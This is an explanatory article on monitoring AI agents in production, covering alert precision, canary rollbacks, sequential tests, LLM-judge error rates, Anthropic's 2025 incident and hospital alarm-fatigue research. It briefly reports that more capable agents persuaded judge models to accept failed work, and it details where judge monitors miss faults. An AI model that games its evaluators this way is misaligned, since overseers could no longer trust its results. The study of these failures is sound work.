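# Alarm fatigue and needless rollbacks in the monitoring of AI agents

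## Alerts, rollbacks and the errors each can make

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as issuing a refund or editing a file. Teams that run agents for real customers cannot read every conversation, so they rely on alerts and rollbacks. An alert is an automatic signal that something may need attention. A rollback returns a live system to an earlier version when a new one seems to misbehave. Either can happen when nothing is wrong with the agent. People who receive many alerts that need no action start to respond late or not at all, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. A team that rolls back a sound release loses any improvements it made. Most of what researchers know about these errors comes from hospital wards, psychology laboratories and cloud services, and the few measurements on AI agents are recent.

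### One release, from signal to rollback

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that answers customers' messages and pays refunds. When a customer asks for money back, the agent checks the refund policy, calls the refund tool and verifies the result. *Agent System Operations* (2026) reproduces a log with much the same steps. The retailer's engineers rewrite the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. (Switching to a newer model would raise the same questions.) The new prompt passes their tests, so they use it for 5% of conversations and keep the old prompt for the rest.

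In a staged rollout, developers release a new version to a small share of traffic, called the canary, and then widen the release step by step. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guidance for reliability engineers, calls the rest of the traffic the control. Agent developers also use staged rollouts. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), new versions start at 1–5% of traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting at 5–10% and monitoring for 24 to 48 hours, with an immediate rollback if the metrics drop.

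At the retailer, the new prompt causes the agent to leave out an order number, and one refund call in five fails. These failures are hard to see in a chart of all conversations. In Google's example of a web service with the same figures, a 20% failure rate in 5% of the traffic comes to 1% overall, which may look like ordinary errors. The retailer's monitoring system therefore counts failures separately for each version, and an alert fires because the canary's failure rate is too far above the control's.

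An alert can be a ticket, which waits in a queue for working hours, or a page, which interrupts the engineer on duty at once. This one is a page because customers' money is at stake. But the retailer has also set an automated trigger, a rule that stops or reverses a release without waiting for a person. Before the engineer has opened her laptop, the trigger has carried out a rollback, returning every conversation to the old prompt. If she had been watching and thought the new prompt wasn't at fault, she could have used an override, a decision to let the release continue despite the trigger.

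Teams differ in how much they leave to the trigger. Google suggests pausing and rolling back at this point, or perhaps having a human troubleshoot. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) pairs agent canaries with automatic triggers, including alerts for leaked data and abnormal patterns of tool calls. One enterprise system in the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) connects its alerts to a circuit breaker that suspends the agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop. It also points out that restoring the old configuration does not reverse what the agent has already done in the world, a limit that matters more for agents than for web pages. If an agent using the new prompt had paid some refunds twice, somebody would still have to claim the money back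 after the rollback.

### The signals

Failed refunds are tool errors, which are the natural first thing to monitor in an agent that acts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking each agent's failure rate over time, since a sudden jump suggests either a regression (a change that made the agent worse) or a shift in the requests. An error count misses a refund issued for the wrong amount, because the tool still returns a success code. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* describes the same problem in web services, where only end-to-end tests can detect that a page loads with the wrong content.

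Cost depends mostly on how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model reads and writes, because the provider charges for them. It rises when an agent becomes wordy or keeps retrying a failed step. Latency is the time a customer waits. Google advises engineers to measure it separately for successful and failed requests, since some requests fail very quickly and can make the average look good.

Complaints and satisfaction scores most directly reflect what the retailer cares about, but they arrive after the harm. Handoffs to staff come sooner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats a rising share of them as an early warning of declining capability, though a rise may equally come from a broken database or a more careful new version. The agent in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, for example, hands a conversation over when it cannot retrieve the data it needs or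 has low confidence in its answer.

The last common signal is a score from a second language model that judges the conversation. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey in which 92% of teams ran such judges in their software test and release pipelines. In the paper's own comparison, most of the judges' scores kept a stable ratio to human ratings, so a simple correction could convert one to the other. The safety scores diverged most from human ratings.

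### Four outcomes of an alert

At each check there either is a fault or there isn't, and an alert either fires or stays silent.

| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

Three ratios follow from the table. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to a real, significant fault (hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms). Recall is the share of real, significant faults that raise an alert (hits divided by the sum of hits and misses). The false-positive rate is the share of healthy cases that raise an alert (false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct silences). Medical writers call precision the positive predictive value and recall the sensitivity.

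These measures are easy to confuse, but an alert with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still have low precision. If 10 of 100 releases have a real fault, an alert might fire on 8 of the faulty releases (80% recall) and 9 of the 90 sound ones (a 10% false-positive rate). Only 8 of the 17 alerts would then be correct, a precision of 47%, and engineers would spend more than half their investigations on releases with nothing wrong. Precision is this low because the base rate, which is how often the fault occurs among all the cases checked, is only 10%.

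Few published figures of this kind exist for agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 labelled prompts. The judge caught 55% of the failures (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and raised a false alarm in 5% of healthy cases. The paper's planning analysis had assumed 90% and 2%. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted information had entered the agent's working text. A separate monitor that reads the agent's step-by-step records caught all of the corruption cases.

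*Catching One in Five* (2026) found even lower recall in a judge monitoring a live transaction agent. In one batch, the judge caught 2 of the 9 problem patterns that human reviewers had identified. In another batch, of 100 rounds, it flagged no turn as a failure, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. It tended to catch problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, and to miss problems that require following the whole conversation, such as errors about the contents of the cart. The batches were small and came from one product. The judge's rubric also covered only intent, brand voice and personalization, which may explain some of the misses.

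The table omits alerts that are true but require no action. Suppose a refund call times out, the agent tries again two seconds later, and the money arrives. An alert about the timeout is true, but there is nothing to do about it. A false alarm reports a condition that is absent. A nonactionable alarm is any alarm that requires no action, either because it is false or because it is true but unimportant. *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety* (Ruskin and Bliss, 2019) gives a medical example of each. Electric surgical instruments can disturb a heart monitor and make it signal a lethal rhythm the patient does not have. A ventilator's alarm for stopped breathing can go off while a doctor is inserting the breathing tube, when the interruption is real but everyone in the room expects it.

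Better sensors or better data can remove false alarms, but removing true but unimportant ones is harder because someone must first decide what matters. According to the review *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, most publications that try to reduce the number of alarms consider only whether an alarm is technically correct, not whether it is clinically relevant. The international standard for medical alarms does link relevance to action. As *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* summarizes it, an alarm is actionable if it requires an intervention, within a time that depends on its priority, to prevent or counteract a patient's decline.

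Software engineers include importance in their definition of precision. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* counts an event as significant when it consumes a large fraction of the error budget, the number of failures a service can have in a period and still meet its reliability target. By that definition, the alert about the timeout lowers precision just like a false alarm.

### When a rollback is right

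An alert that refunds are failing is correct if they are failing, but rolling back the new version is correct only if that version is causing the failures. A true alert can therefore lead to a needless rollback, the reversal of a version that was not causing the harm that prompted the rollback.

| | The new version causes the harm | Another of the team's changes causes it | None of the team's changes causes it |
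|---|---|---|---|
| **New version reversed** | Justified rollback | Rollback aimed at the wrong change | Needless rollback |
| **New version left running** | Missed rollback | Right for this version, but the harmful change is still live | Right decision |

Google shows how a metric that covers too long a period can cause a needless rollback. An unrelated event causes some errors, and shortly afterwards a 30-minute canary starts. The system that evaluates the canary uses a metric of errors per hour, which still includes the earlier errors, so they are wrongly attributed to the new version. Results can also mislead because the canary and the control often use the same databases and networks. Google warns that a canary with bad results "isn't necessarily at fault".

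Rolling back the wrong change is also needless, and it leaves the real cause live while the team believes the problem is solved. Suppose a second team at the retailer is testing a new version of the payment tool on the same 5% of customers. The new tool causes refunds to fail in that group, but the trigger is tied only to the prompt, so it reverses the prompt. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, partly because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's signals. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that in machine learning, the conditions under which a model works may be shifting during the comparison, and the shift may have corrupted the version that a team built in response to it. Researchers have given little formal attention to how canary methods carry over to that setting.

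Missed rollbacks come from defining acceptable behavior so loosely that bad canaries pass, whereas too strict a definition makes sound ones fail. A rollback trigger that relies on a judge with the recall found in *Catching One in Five* would miss most problems, however quickly it acted on the rest.

It is reasonable to suspect the newest release, because in Google's experience most incidents begin with a push of new software or configuration. But most dips in a metric during a release may still have other causes, and an automated trigger acts on the dip alone. A needless rollback can also be hard to recognize afterwards. If a payment provider's outage ends ten minutes after the rollback, refunds recover and the rollback looks like the cure. Google calls it risky to evaluate a release by comparing the system before and after, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric.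 The same caution applies to evaluating a rollback.

Good records help, particularly with agents, because the model, prompt and tools can each change independently. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* calls for every trace to include the exact versions of all three, and of the policy in force. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends that teams also log when the canary release started and ended, how much traffic it received, which alerts fired and why it was rolled back.

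### Where "alarm fatigue" comes from

The phrase "alarm fatigue" comes from hospital monitoring, where bedside devices sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level goes outside set limits. It was in use by 2011, when the *Boston Globe* put it in a headline about a patient's death. That year the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation published the proceedings of a summit on medical alarms. AAMI (2011) acknowledged that the field had no standard definition of the phrase and gave several descriptions instead, including a caregiver overwhelmed by alarm conditions and a patient who cannot rest because of the noise.

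The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* on 8 April 2013. It was number 50 in the commission's Sentinel Event Alerts, which warn hospitals about kinds of accident that kill or gravely injure patients. The alert describes clinicians who grow desensitized to constant alarms, most of which need no response, and who then turn the volume down, switch alarms off or set limits that are unsafe for the patient. In one case, from the summer of 2010, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury from a falling branch. Alarms signaled a racing heart and dropping oxygen levels, but staff responded only after an hour, when a critical alarm showed that he had stopped breathing. He died several days later.

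The Commission's database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, and 80 of them ended in death. Someone had wrongly turned an alarm off in 36 of the 98 events, and the alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, so part of the record concerns too few alarms. The document lists alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. Most of the reporting is voluntary, and the Commission warns against drawing conclusions about frequency or trend. The Hospitalist (2015) reported that accredited hospitals nevertheless had to identify their most important alarms from January 2014, and that from January 2016 they would need policies on matters such as who may change the settings.

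Definitions of alarm fatigue vary. Ruskin and Bliss define it by behavior, as a longer response time or a lower response rate caused by excessive alarms. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications, found that many offered no formal definition, and proposed one that also includes sensory overload and emotional strain. The behavioral definition is more useful for software because a team can count late and missing responses in its own logs. When clinicians dismiss warnings from computerized prescribing systems, the usual term is the closely related "alert fatigue". According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US health agency, people rarely discussed alert fatigue before electronic records spread.

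Reliability engineers, who keep online services running, recognized their own situation in the hospital's: one person on duty, many automatic signals, and thresholds that somebody else had set. In *Tackling Alert Fatigue*, a set of slides on monitoring at Twitter, McCaffrey (2016) adapted a sentence from a study of cardiac alarms about nurses losing their sense of urgency when alarms are more often false than true. She replaced the nurses with the on-call engineer and the alarms with alerts, and changed almost nothing else. This was an analogy, unsupported by measurements of engineers, but the complaint was familiar in the trade. Google's *On-Call* prints a reader's question from a team whose engineer received about a hundred pages in a typical 24-hour shift. Many of those pages went ignored, with the real problems buried among them, and the team asked where to start.

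## Why most alarms about rare faults are false

An alert that classifies nearly every release correctly can still be wrong most of the times it fires. When few releases are harmful, flagging even a small share of the many sound releases by mistake can produce more false alerts than true ones.

### Precision from three numbers

Suppose 2% of the retailer's releases are harmful, and its alert has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 releases, 20 are harmful, and the alert fires on 19 of them. It also fires on 49 of the 980 sound releases. The engineers receive 68 alerts, 19 of them correct, so precision is about 28%.

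Bayes' rule gives the same result for any base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here, 1.9% of all releases are harmful and raise an alert, and 4.9% are sound but also raise one. The share of alerts that come from harmful releases is therefore 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or 28%.

Writing the rule in odds makes it easier to see which number to improve. Before any alert, the odds that a release is harmful are 1 to 49. An alert multiplies those odds by *r*/*f*, which is 19, raising them to 19 to 49. Perfect recall would increase the multiplier only to 20 and precision to 29%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would increase them to 95 and 66%. With recall held at 95%, precision varies as follows.

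| False-positive rate | 10% of releases harmful | 2% harmful | 0.5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 68% | 28% | 9% |
| **1%** | 91% | 66% | 32% |
| **0.1%** | 99% | 95% | 83% |

Reading along a row shows that if the retailer improves its tests and ships fewer harmful releases, the precision of an unchanged alert falls. Engineers who used to find the alert useful may come to regard it as a nuisance. The absence of an alert is still very reliable in the 2% example, where 931 of the 932 releases that raise no alert are sound.

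Few teams know the base rate of harmful releases, or the recall and false-positive rate of their own alerts. To measure the base rate and recall, they have to find the harmful releases that nobody noticed, and to measure the false-positive rate, they have to investigate enough alerts to confirm which ones were false.

### Many measures at once

The retailer monitors tool errors, cost, latency, complaints, handoffs and judge scores, and splits several of them by country, which brings it to 20 checks. Suppose each check fires on 1% of healthy releases, independently of the others. The chance that none fires on a healthy release is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82%, so 18% of healthy releases raise at least one alert. If 20 of 1,000 releases are harmful, about 178 of the 980 healthy ones raise an alert. Even if the checks catch all 20 harmful releases, precision is only about 10%.

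Real measures are rarely independent. A slow database, for example, raises latency, retries and cost together. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false alerts, which is still 200 for every 1,000 healthy releases (20 checks × 1% × 1,000), but it concentrates them in fewer releases. Independent checks would spread those 200 alerts over about 182 releases. If all 20 checks always fired together, the alerts would fall on just 10 releases. Precision counted by release would return to about 66%, because the 20 checks would act as one. But the engineer would see 20 alerts on each of those 10 releases, which would look like strong confirmation while providing no more evidence than a single alert.

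The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the team's acceptable false-positive rate by the number of checks. To keep the total within 1% with 20 checks, each check may fire on only 0.05% of healthy releases. This works however the checks are correlated, because the chance that at least one fires cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. The correction lowers recall, because each check then needs a larger difference before it fires.

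### Looking again and again

A canary comparison runs for minutes or hours while its dashboard keeps refreshing. Many dashboards report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were the same. If engineers choose a sample size in advance, look once, and raise an alert when the p-value is below 5%, they will raise alerts on 5% of healthy releases. If they look at every refresh and act the first time the p-value falls below 5%, the false alarm rate will be higher than 5%, because each look adds another chance of a false alarm.

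Successive checks share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than they would with independent checks. But they never stop accumulating, because a random difference measured in standard errors keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, simulated a standard test on data with no real effect and checked the p-value continuously. The false-positive rate had more than doubled by 10,000 observations, and it reaches 100% with unlimited data. In the retailer's case, doubling the false-positive rate from 5% to 10% would reduce precision from 28% to 16%.

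Their solution is a sequential test, which keeps the false-positive rate below a chosen level however often anyone looks. Their version tracks a ratio that measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference. Since nobody knows how large the difference would be, the test averages over the plausible sizes. The ratio starts at 1, and if the versions are the same, its expected value stays at 1, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays fair games without borrowing has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. So the test raises an alert when the ratio reaches 20, and at most 5% of healthy releases will ever trigger one. For a 1% limit, the threshold is 100. An "always-valid" p-value is the smallest such limit at which the test would already have raised an alert.

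This protection usually makes a test somewhat slower. Johari and colleagues, all of whom worked for or advised the testing company Optimizely, compared their sequential test with a fixed-sample test using data from more than 40,000 experiments on a commercial platform. When the fixed test's sample size suited the effect actually observed, the sequential test was sometimes faster but could also need two to three times as many observations. But experimenters seldom know the effect in advance, and when the fixed test was planned for an effect that was off by 30% or 50%, the sequential test typically finished much sooner.

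Netflix applied the idea to software releases. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) explain that the company's developers hoped to catch faults early by repeating tests designed for a single use. The new method compares the whole distribution of a metric, because a release can leave the average delay unchanged while making the longest delays worse. It draws a band of uncertainty around each version's distribution and raises an alert when the two bands separate. The bands are wide enough to be valid at all sample sizes at once. By the paper's formulas, at 1,000 observations and a 5% error level, each band is about twice as wide as one designed for a single look, and it needs roughly four times the data to become as narrow. Because the test of a healthy release would otherwise usually run forever, the test also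 stops when it can rule out any difference larger than a tolerance the developer has set.

Lindon and colleagues measured the harm from repeated testing by simulating 100 comparisons between identical groups. They tested each comparison after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests, set to a 5% error rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while the sequential test raised none. If a trigger for the retailer's releases had a false-positive rate around 60%, only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

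The paper also describes two real faults. In one, a new version of the Netflix app made programs slower to start, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. In the other, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. The company's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. Two successes chosen for a paper do not establish how often the system raises false alarms in daily use, so the simulation is better evidence of that. Lindon and colleagues warn that rare events, such as playback on a seldom-used device, take longer to test, and that usage patterns may shift in the meantime.

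Later work has made sequential tests more practical. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) uses regression to remove some of the unrelated variation, which shortens canary tests at a streaming company. Adobe built the same kind of continuous monitoring into its commercial testing service, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) examines it on thousands of real experiments.

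A team that tracks many metrics and checks them repeatedly needs to correct for both. Johari and colleagues prove that the Bonferroni correction keeps its guarantee when a team applies it to always-valid p-values and stops whenever it likes. They prove the same for one version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. The version designed for independent metrics can lose its guarantee when the stopping time depends on the results.

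Limiting the share of false findings does not directly guarantee precision when a team applies the limit to one release at a time. Every finding on a healthy release is false, so a 5% limit only means that at most 5% of healthy releases raise an alert. Precision still depends on the base rate of faults. A sequential test set to 5% likewise guarantees the retailer no better than the original 28% precision, provided that recall stays at 95%.

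### Identical agents with different results

Statistical tests need enough data to account for random variation, and agents vary a great deal. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It covered 12 combinations of three models, two sets of agent software and two settings for randomness, and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the combination.

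Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which should make it always choose the most probable next token, did not remove the variation. One agent at that setting solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. Rounding in parallel calculations can change a single token, and the agent may then follow a different strategy. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

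These figures allow a rough estimate of how often noise alone would trigger a rollback. Suppose a team runs its test suite once on each version and rejects the new version if it scores at least 3 points lower. Several of the agents had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. The difference between the scores of two identical versions would then have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the team would reject the new version about 8% of the time. With the retailer's base rate and 95% recall, precision would be 20%. If the team averaged five runs of each version, it would reject fewer than 0.1% of identical versions.

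An agent's results on individual tasks vary more between runs than its overall score does. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. An alert tied to a single test point would therefore fire far more often than one tied to the overall score. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the greatest variation on complex tasks that involve several applications, where an early difference has more chances to compound.

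Variation also makes alerts harder to investigate. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent had mixed results on about 37% of the tasks when it attempted each one five times. An engineer who replays a failed conversation and sees it succeed therefore has little reason to conclude that the alert was false, since the fault may appear only some of the time.

### Small segments and changing requests

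Live traffic adds variation because each version also serves different customers. The problem is worst when a team divides its traffic into segments, such as languages or types of request, to find faults that affect only some customers. Suppose the retailer's canary handles 1,000 conversations a day in 20 segments of 50, and 10% of conversations normally end in a handoff to staff. Each segment then averages five handoffs a day, but chance alone produces ten or more in about 2.5% of segments. A rule that fires when a segment's handoff rate doubles would fire at least once on about 39% of days, even if the new version had no fault. With 500 conversations per segment, chance would almost never double the rate.

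Customers also change what they ask for. After a holiday, the retailer receives more requests for refunds, which need more tool calls and handoffs than questions about opening hours. Cost, latency and handoffs then rise even though the agent is working as before. Comparing the canary with a control running at the same time largely removes this effect, provided that the system assigns customers at random. The effect remains if an alert compares today with last week, or if the canary is confined to the only country that has the holiday.

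### Errors by the judge

A judge model adds its own false positives to all of these. The Gemini judge described earlier has 55% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, so if 5% of conversations contained a fault, 37% of its flags would be correct. The base rate here is the share of faulty conversations, which may be very different from the share of harmful releases.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured false positives more directly. He simulated a customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the rules, recorded 100 correct runs, and made 300 faulty ones by changing a single step in each, for example by skipping the eligibility check before a refund. He created every fault himself, so he did not need people to label the runs. He then asked several judges which runs were faulty. The judges in this table used two small open models from 2024, so stronger models may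 do much better.

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 5% of runs are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, reading the request and final reply | 61% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, checking every step | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checking every step | 99% | 100% | 5% |

The Llama judge has the highest recall, but it flagged every correct run, so its precision equals the base rate and its flags don't help distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. Recall published without a false-positive rate can therefore be worthless. The reply-only judge has a similar weakness. Four of the six fault types left the final reply unchanged, so it had no way to detect them. It still scored 34% to 76% recall on these faults, but it flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from.

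The perfect score in the second row also needs caution. With no false alarms in 100 correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% (the top of the 95% confidence interval), which would lower precision to 55%. Showing that precision is at least 90% at this base rate and recall would take more than 700 correct runs without a false alarm.

False positives also hide real changes. If 5% of conversations are faulty, the reply-only judge flags 34.4% of all conversations. If faults double to 10%, it flags 35.8%. That increase of 1.4 points is about the size of the random error in a sample of 1,000 conversations, so a team watching this score could miss a release that doubled the fault rate.

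A judge's false-positive rate can also change without any change in the agent. The reply-only judge flagged between 0% and 76% of correct runs, depending on the type of request. Suppose it flagged 76% of one type and none of the others. If that type grew from 10% to 20% of traffic, the share of flagged conversations would rise from 7.6% to 15.2%. Software updates can have a similar effect. When Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the program that serves the model, the judge's rates on the invisible faults fell to between 20% and 26%.

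An agent's improvement can also change the judge's errors. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three fixed judges on 35 public versions of one coding agent. The study grouped successive versions into 20 pairs, compared them on 250 software problems, and checked the judges' verdicts against the results of each project's tests. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between the old and new versions in a way that distorted the comparison. More capable agents also persuaded the judges to accept more of their failed work, so the judges missed more faults.

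Li's customer-service data show more clearly how a needless rollback could happen. One agent scored nine points higher than another on the benchmark, yet one judge ranked it lower because of a procedural habit that had no effect on the benchmark score. If the higher-scoring agent had been the new version, a rollback trigger relying on that judge could have reversed an improvement. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the habit mattered to customers, which the benchmark did not measure.

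Correcting the judge's score for the new version using error rates estimated from labeled samples of the old version's work can make the comparison less accurate. In Li's coding data, this correction increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by the gap between the share of good work and the share of bad work that the judge accepts, so if that gap is 0.5, a 4-point bias toward the new version becomes 8 points. Li therefore recommends checking a sample of both versions' current outputs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and proposes combining random audits with sequential monitoring, but this method has not yet been tried on real agents.

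Error rates vary from judge to judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods on five models, using 931 recorded runs of phone agents, and found that accuracy depended heavily on both the method and the model. Teams also need to measure the whole path from judge to alert. In *Catching One in Five*, the release gate that flagged none of 100 rounds was never connected to the judge's quality scores. In a larger set of 220 rounds, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs on 125, but none of the notes reached the gate. Connecting the notes to the gate would have raised an alert on 57% of rounds, so the team would first need to know how many of them were wrong.

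### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

The same noise that causes false alarms can conceal a real fault, as Anthropic found in August 2025. Users complained that its Claude models had become worse, and the company took weeks to trace the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the delay.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Even if every one of those requests had failed, the overall failure rate would have risen by less than one percentage point, less than the usual variation between identical runs in the coding study. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other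 interfered with how the model chose its next word.

On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the traffic change, which seemed ordinary.

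None of Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks or canary releases revealed the problem. The company concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations", which missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Anthropic reversed the changes behind the second and third bugs between 2 and 12 September and began deploying a fix for the first on 4 September. It reversed the change behind the third bug for Sonnet 4 too, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault there, so that rollback may have been needless. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

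In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Continuous evaluation would have given Anthropic many more chances to notice the misdirected requests. But it also involves testing noisy data many more times, so thresholds designed for a single test before release would regularly produce false alarms.

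## What happens to nurses' responses when most alarms need no action

Bedside monitors check several vital signs continuously, so they produce false alarms for much the same reasons as software monitoring systems do. Researchers have counted these alarms and, in a few hospitals, filmed how nurses respond to them.

### How many alarms there are

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients, and their monitors generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms came to 187 per occupied bed per day, with an average of 66 beds occupied. At that rate, a nurse caring for two patients would hear an alarm from their monitors about every four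 minutes.

Four nurse scientists compared 12,671 arrhythmia alarms, which report an abnormal heart rhythm, with the recorded heart traces and judged 88.8% of them false. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. The 88.8% applies only to the alarms they checked, about 1% of the month's 1,154,201 arrhythmia alarms. Those alarms belonged to six types that the researchers considered important enough to sound aloud, and other types may have had a different error rate.

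Many of the true alarms needed no action either. The reviewers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal heart rhythm, but 93% of these episodes ended too soon to warrant treatment. Some false alarms had trivial causes, such as a patient brushing their teeth. Others occurred when the monitor misread a weak signal from one electrode even though another had a clear one. GE Healthcare, which made the monitors, paid for the study, but according to the paper, it took no part in collecting or analyzing the data.

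The problem also occurs outside rich hospitals. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 16,212 hours of oxygen and pulse monitoring for 49 premature babies in a Nairobi newborn unit. The devices produced 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. The upper alarm limit for blood oxygen, set at 96%, contributed to the total. This limit is meant for babies receiving extra oxygen, because too much can harm them. Staff were supposed to disable it for the other babies but did not always do so, and 44.5% of all oxygen readings were above it.

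Masabo and colleagues inferred that many alarms were unimportant because they were short, but a short alarm is not necessarily a false one. Neither study timed nurses' responses, so neither can show whether so many alarms make nurses slower to respond.

### Response times in a children's hospital

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, used video to determine when each alarm sounded, whether it mattered and when somebody came. They filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours. Half of the sessions were in intensive care, with children who needed a ventilator or drugs to support the heart, and half were on a general ward. Up to six small cameras covered the monitor, the patient, and the doors and windows. When alarm data were available, the researchers first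 approached nurses whose patients were in the top quarter for alarms, because they wanted to study the effect of frequent alarms rather than estimate how common alarms were.

The sessions produced 5,070 alarms, of which 2,445 reported a clinical condition such as low oxygen. Reviewers judged whether each one was valid, meaning that it correctly identified the patient's condition, and whether it was actionable. An actionable alarm was valid and either led staff to treat the patient or consult a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so but was missed or misread.

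By this standard, 12.9% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 1.0% of those on the ward were actionable. In intensive care, 76% of alarms were valid, so most of the needless ones were true but unimportant. For example, 95% of heart-rate alarms there were valid, but only 1% were actionable. On the ward, only 39% of alarms were valid, and most of the needless ones were false.

The researchers measured response time from the start of an alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a door or window. They included only alarms that might have signaled an emergency and that sounded when no clinician was in the room. Most of these alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but the message gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

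For each alarm, the researchers counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the preceding 120 minutes and sorted the counts into three groups. They excluded the first two hours of every session because the counts there would be incomplete, which left 647 alarms.

| Unit and earlier nonactionable alarms | Alarms timed | Median response | Time to answer 90% of alarms | Modeled response (95% confidence interval) |
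|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intensive care, 0–29** | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 2.8 min (1.9–3.8) |
| **Intensive care, 30–79** | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 5.3 min (4.0–6.7) |
| **Intensive care, 80 or more** | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.5 min (4.3–12.7) |
| **Ward, 0–29** | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min | 7.7 min (6.3–9.1) |
| **Ward, 30–79** | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min | 11.5 min (9.6–13.3) |
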